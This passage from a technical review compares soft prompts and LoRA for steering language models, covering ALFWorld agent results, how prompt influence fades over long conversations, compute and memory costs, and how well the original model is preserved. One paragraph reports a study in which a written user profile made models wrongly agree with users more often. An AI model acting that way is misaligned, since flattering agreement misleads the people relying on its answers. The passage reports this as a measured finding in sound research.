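The soft prompt won on office documents but did worse than no skill on spreadsheets. On ALFWorld, the soft prompt began as an exact copy of the written skill's embeddings and scored 79.1%, but training lowered that to 71.6%. A full-length soft prompt for spreadsheets similarly fell from 52.5% to 35.7%. The frozen model and the number of vectors were the same before and after training, so neither can explain the decline. Training fitted the vectors to GPT-5.5's responses in only 31 successful ALFWorld games and 61 spreadsheet tasks, which may have been too few.

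A more controlled ALFWorld experiment went better. It used Qwen3.5-4B and 2,806 vectors, again copied from a written skill, and made the model state each action without writing anything first. Training on 294 of GPT-5.5's decisions raised the number of games won from 44 to 91 out of 134. The median game length fell from 50 steps, the maximum, to eight, and the share of games in which the model looped fell from 48% to 22%.

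The learned values clearly mattered here. The model won only 49 games when the researchers moved the starting vectors the same distance in a random direction, and replacing each trained vector with the nearest word embedding brought the total back to 44. With the trained vectors, the model also won at least 83 games when the researchers reworded the instructions, changed their layout or added irrelevant text.

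The doubling seems mainly to reflect training recovering what the model lost when it had to act at once. With the untrained vectors, the same model won about 89 games when it could write freely before acting. The recovery is still useful because acting without written reasoning takes much less compute. Tao and colleagues didn't test LoRA on any of the agent tasks, so the results don't show whether weight updates would have done better.

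### Long conversations

A soft prompt's share of attention can shrink as a conversation grows, but no published study appears to have measured whether a trained soft prompt loses its effect over many turns. The ALFWorld games last up to 50 steps, but they don't test this because the model sees only the two most recent entries in the game's history at each step, so the text sharing attention with the soft prompt hardly grows.

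*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that chatbots drift away from their written system prompts during a dialogue and that attention to the system prompt decays. The paper proposes that this decay causes the drift. A method that increases attention to the system prompt gave a better balance between stability and performance than two alternatives.

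Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the fading inside the network. He ran a model on two different prompts followed by the same human-written text and compared the hidden states at each point. Any difference had to come from the prompts. After t tokens, the difference was roughly proportional to

t^(−α),

with α between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers of trained models. Ten times as much text thus leaves 20% to 28% of the difference. The measurements extend to about 2,000 tokens, which is short for a conversation.

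The behaviour may not fade as fast as this decay, because in a real conversation the model's earlier replies stay in the context. If a soft prompt makes the first ten replies brief, those replies become examples of brevity for the eleventh. Xiang deliberately removed this effect by using the same text after both prompts.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how the effect of a written user profile changes over a long conversation. At the start, the profile raised the rate at which models wrongly agreed with the user by 7.0 percentage points. The increase fell to 3.9 points after 32,000 tokens of analytical discussion, and to 1.8 points after 32,000 tokens of conversation that matched the profile. The second drop may be larger because the conversation had already revealed what the profile contained, in which case the profile was redundant rather than forgotten.

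Trained vectors could lose influence more slowly than written prompts as a conversation grows, since training can give them keys that attract more attention. *From Noise to Diversity* found that attention to its random vectors fell as a single answer grew, but those vectors were untrained. Training on long conversations would be the obvious remedy, though nobody seems to have tested it on soft prompts. Template markers might lose less influence, since they recur with every turn. Weight updates change the computation at every token, however long the conversation is, so they don't compete for attention in this way.

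### Running costs and the original model

A merged LoRA adds no computation at inference, whereas a soft prompt lengthens every input. The figures in PEFT-Bench imply that 100 soft-prompt vectors added about 1.6 trillion operations per input, increasing the 8-billion-parameter model's computation by roughly a third. Prefix tuning added almost no computation because its keys and values are already stored.

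A developer can avoid most of the extra computation for a soft prompt at the start of the input by computing its keys and values once and reusing them. In the 7-billion-parameter running example, these take about 0.5 megabytes per vector at 16 bits per number, and all conversations can share one copy. Soft prompts can also save computation when they replace a long written prompt. Tao and colleagues trained 32-vector prompts that replaced documents of 407 to 2,035 tokens.

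Prompt tuning can use more memory than LoRA even when it trains fewer parameters. The PEFT-Bench figures imply peak memory of about 42 gigabytes for prompt tuning and 28 for LoRA. The gap is partly due to a jump in prompt tuning's memory use during the first thousand steps.

One frozen model can serve many soft prompts at once. LoRA also allows switching between behaviours if the developer keeps its matrices separate from the model's weights, but this gives up the speed gained by merging them. Combining two behaviours is harder. When Tao and colleagues joined two separately trained soft prompts for ALFWorld, the model matched the teacher's choice in 17 to 19 of 31 decisions, compared with 23 for the better prompt alone. One of the two prompts hadn't worked well by itself, so this is only weak evidence that combining prompts hurts performance.

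Soft prompts are clearly better at preserving the original model, but how much this matters depends on how the developer uses them. In the image study, the LoRA that matched the soft prompt's detection score reduced the model's accuracy on general questions about images by 35%, and the largest LoRA reduced it by 56%. The soft prompt caused no loss because the researchers left it out for those questions. A developer could also switch off an unmerged LoRA and get the original model back exactly, so the study compared a LoRA turned on with a soft prompt turned off. LoRA doesn't always do this much damage. At rank 4, it changed average performance on a different test, locating objects from descriptions, by only 0.01 points.

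A chat assistant's soft prompt must stay on for every request, so being able to remove it doesn't protect the assistant's other abilities. In tests by Tang and colleagues, an ordinary soft prompt trained for safety cut Qwen2-VL-7B's general score by nearly half, even though the original weights were unchanged. A fair comparison for chat would test the model with the soft prompt on, then with LoRA on, using the same wide range of requests.
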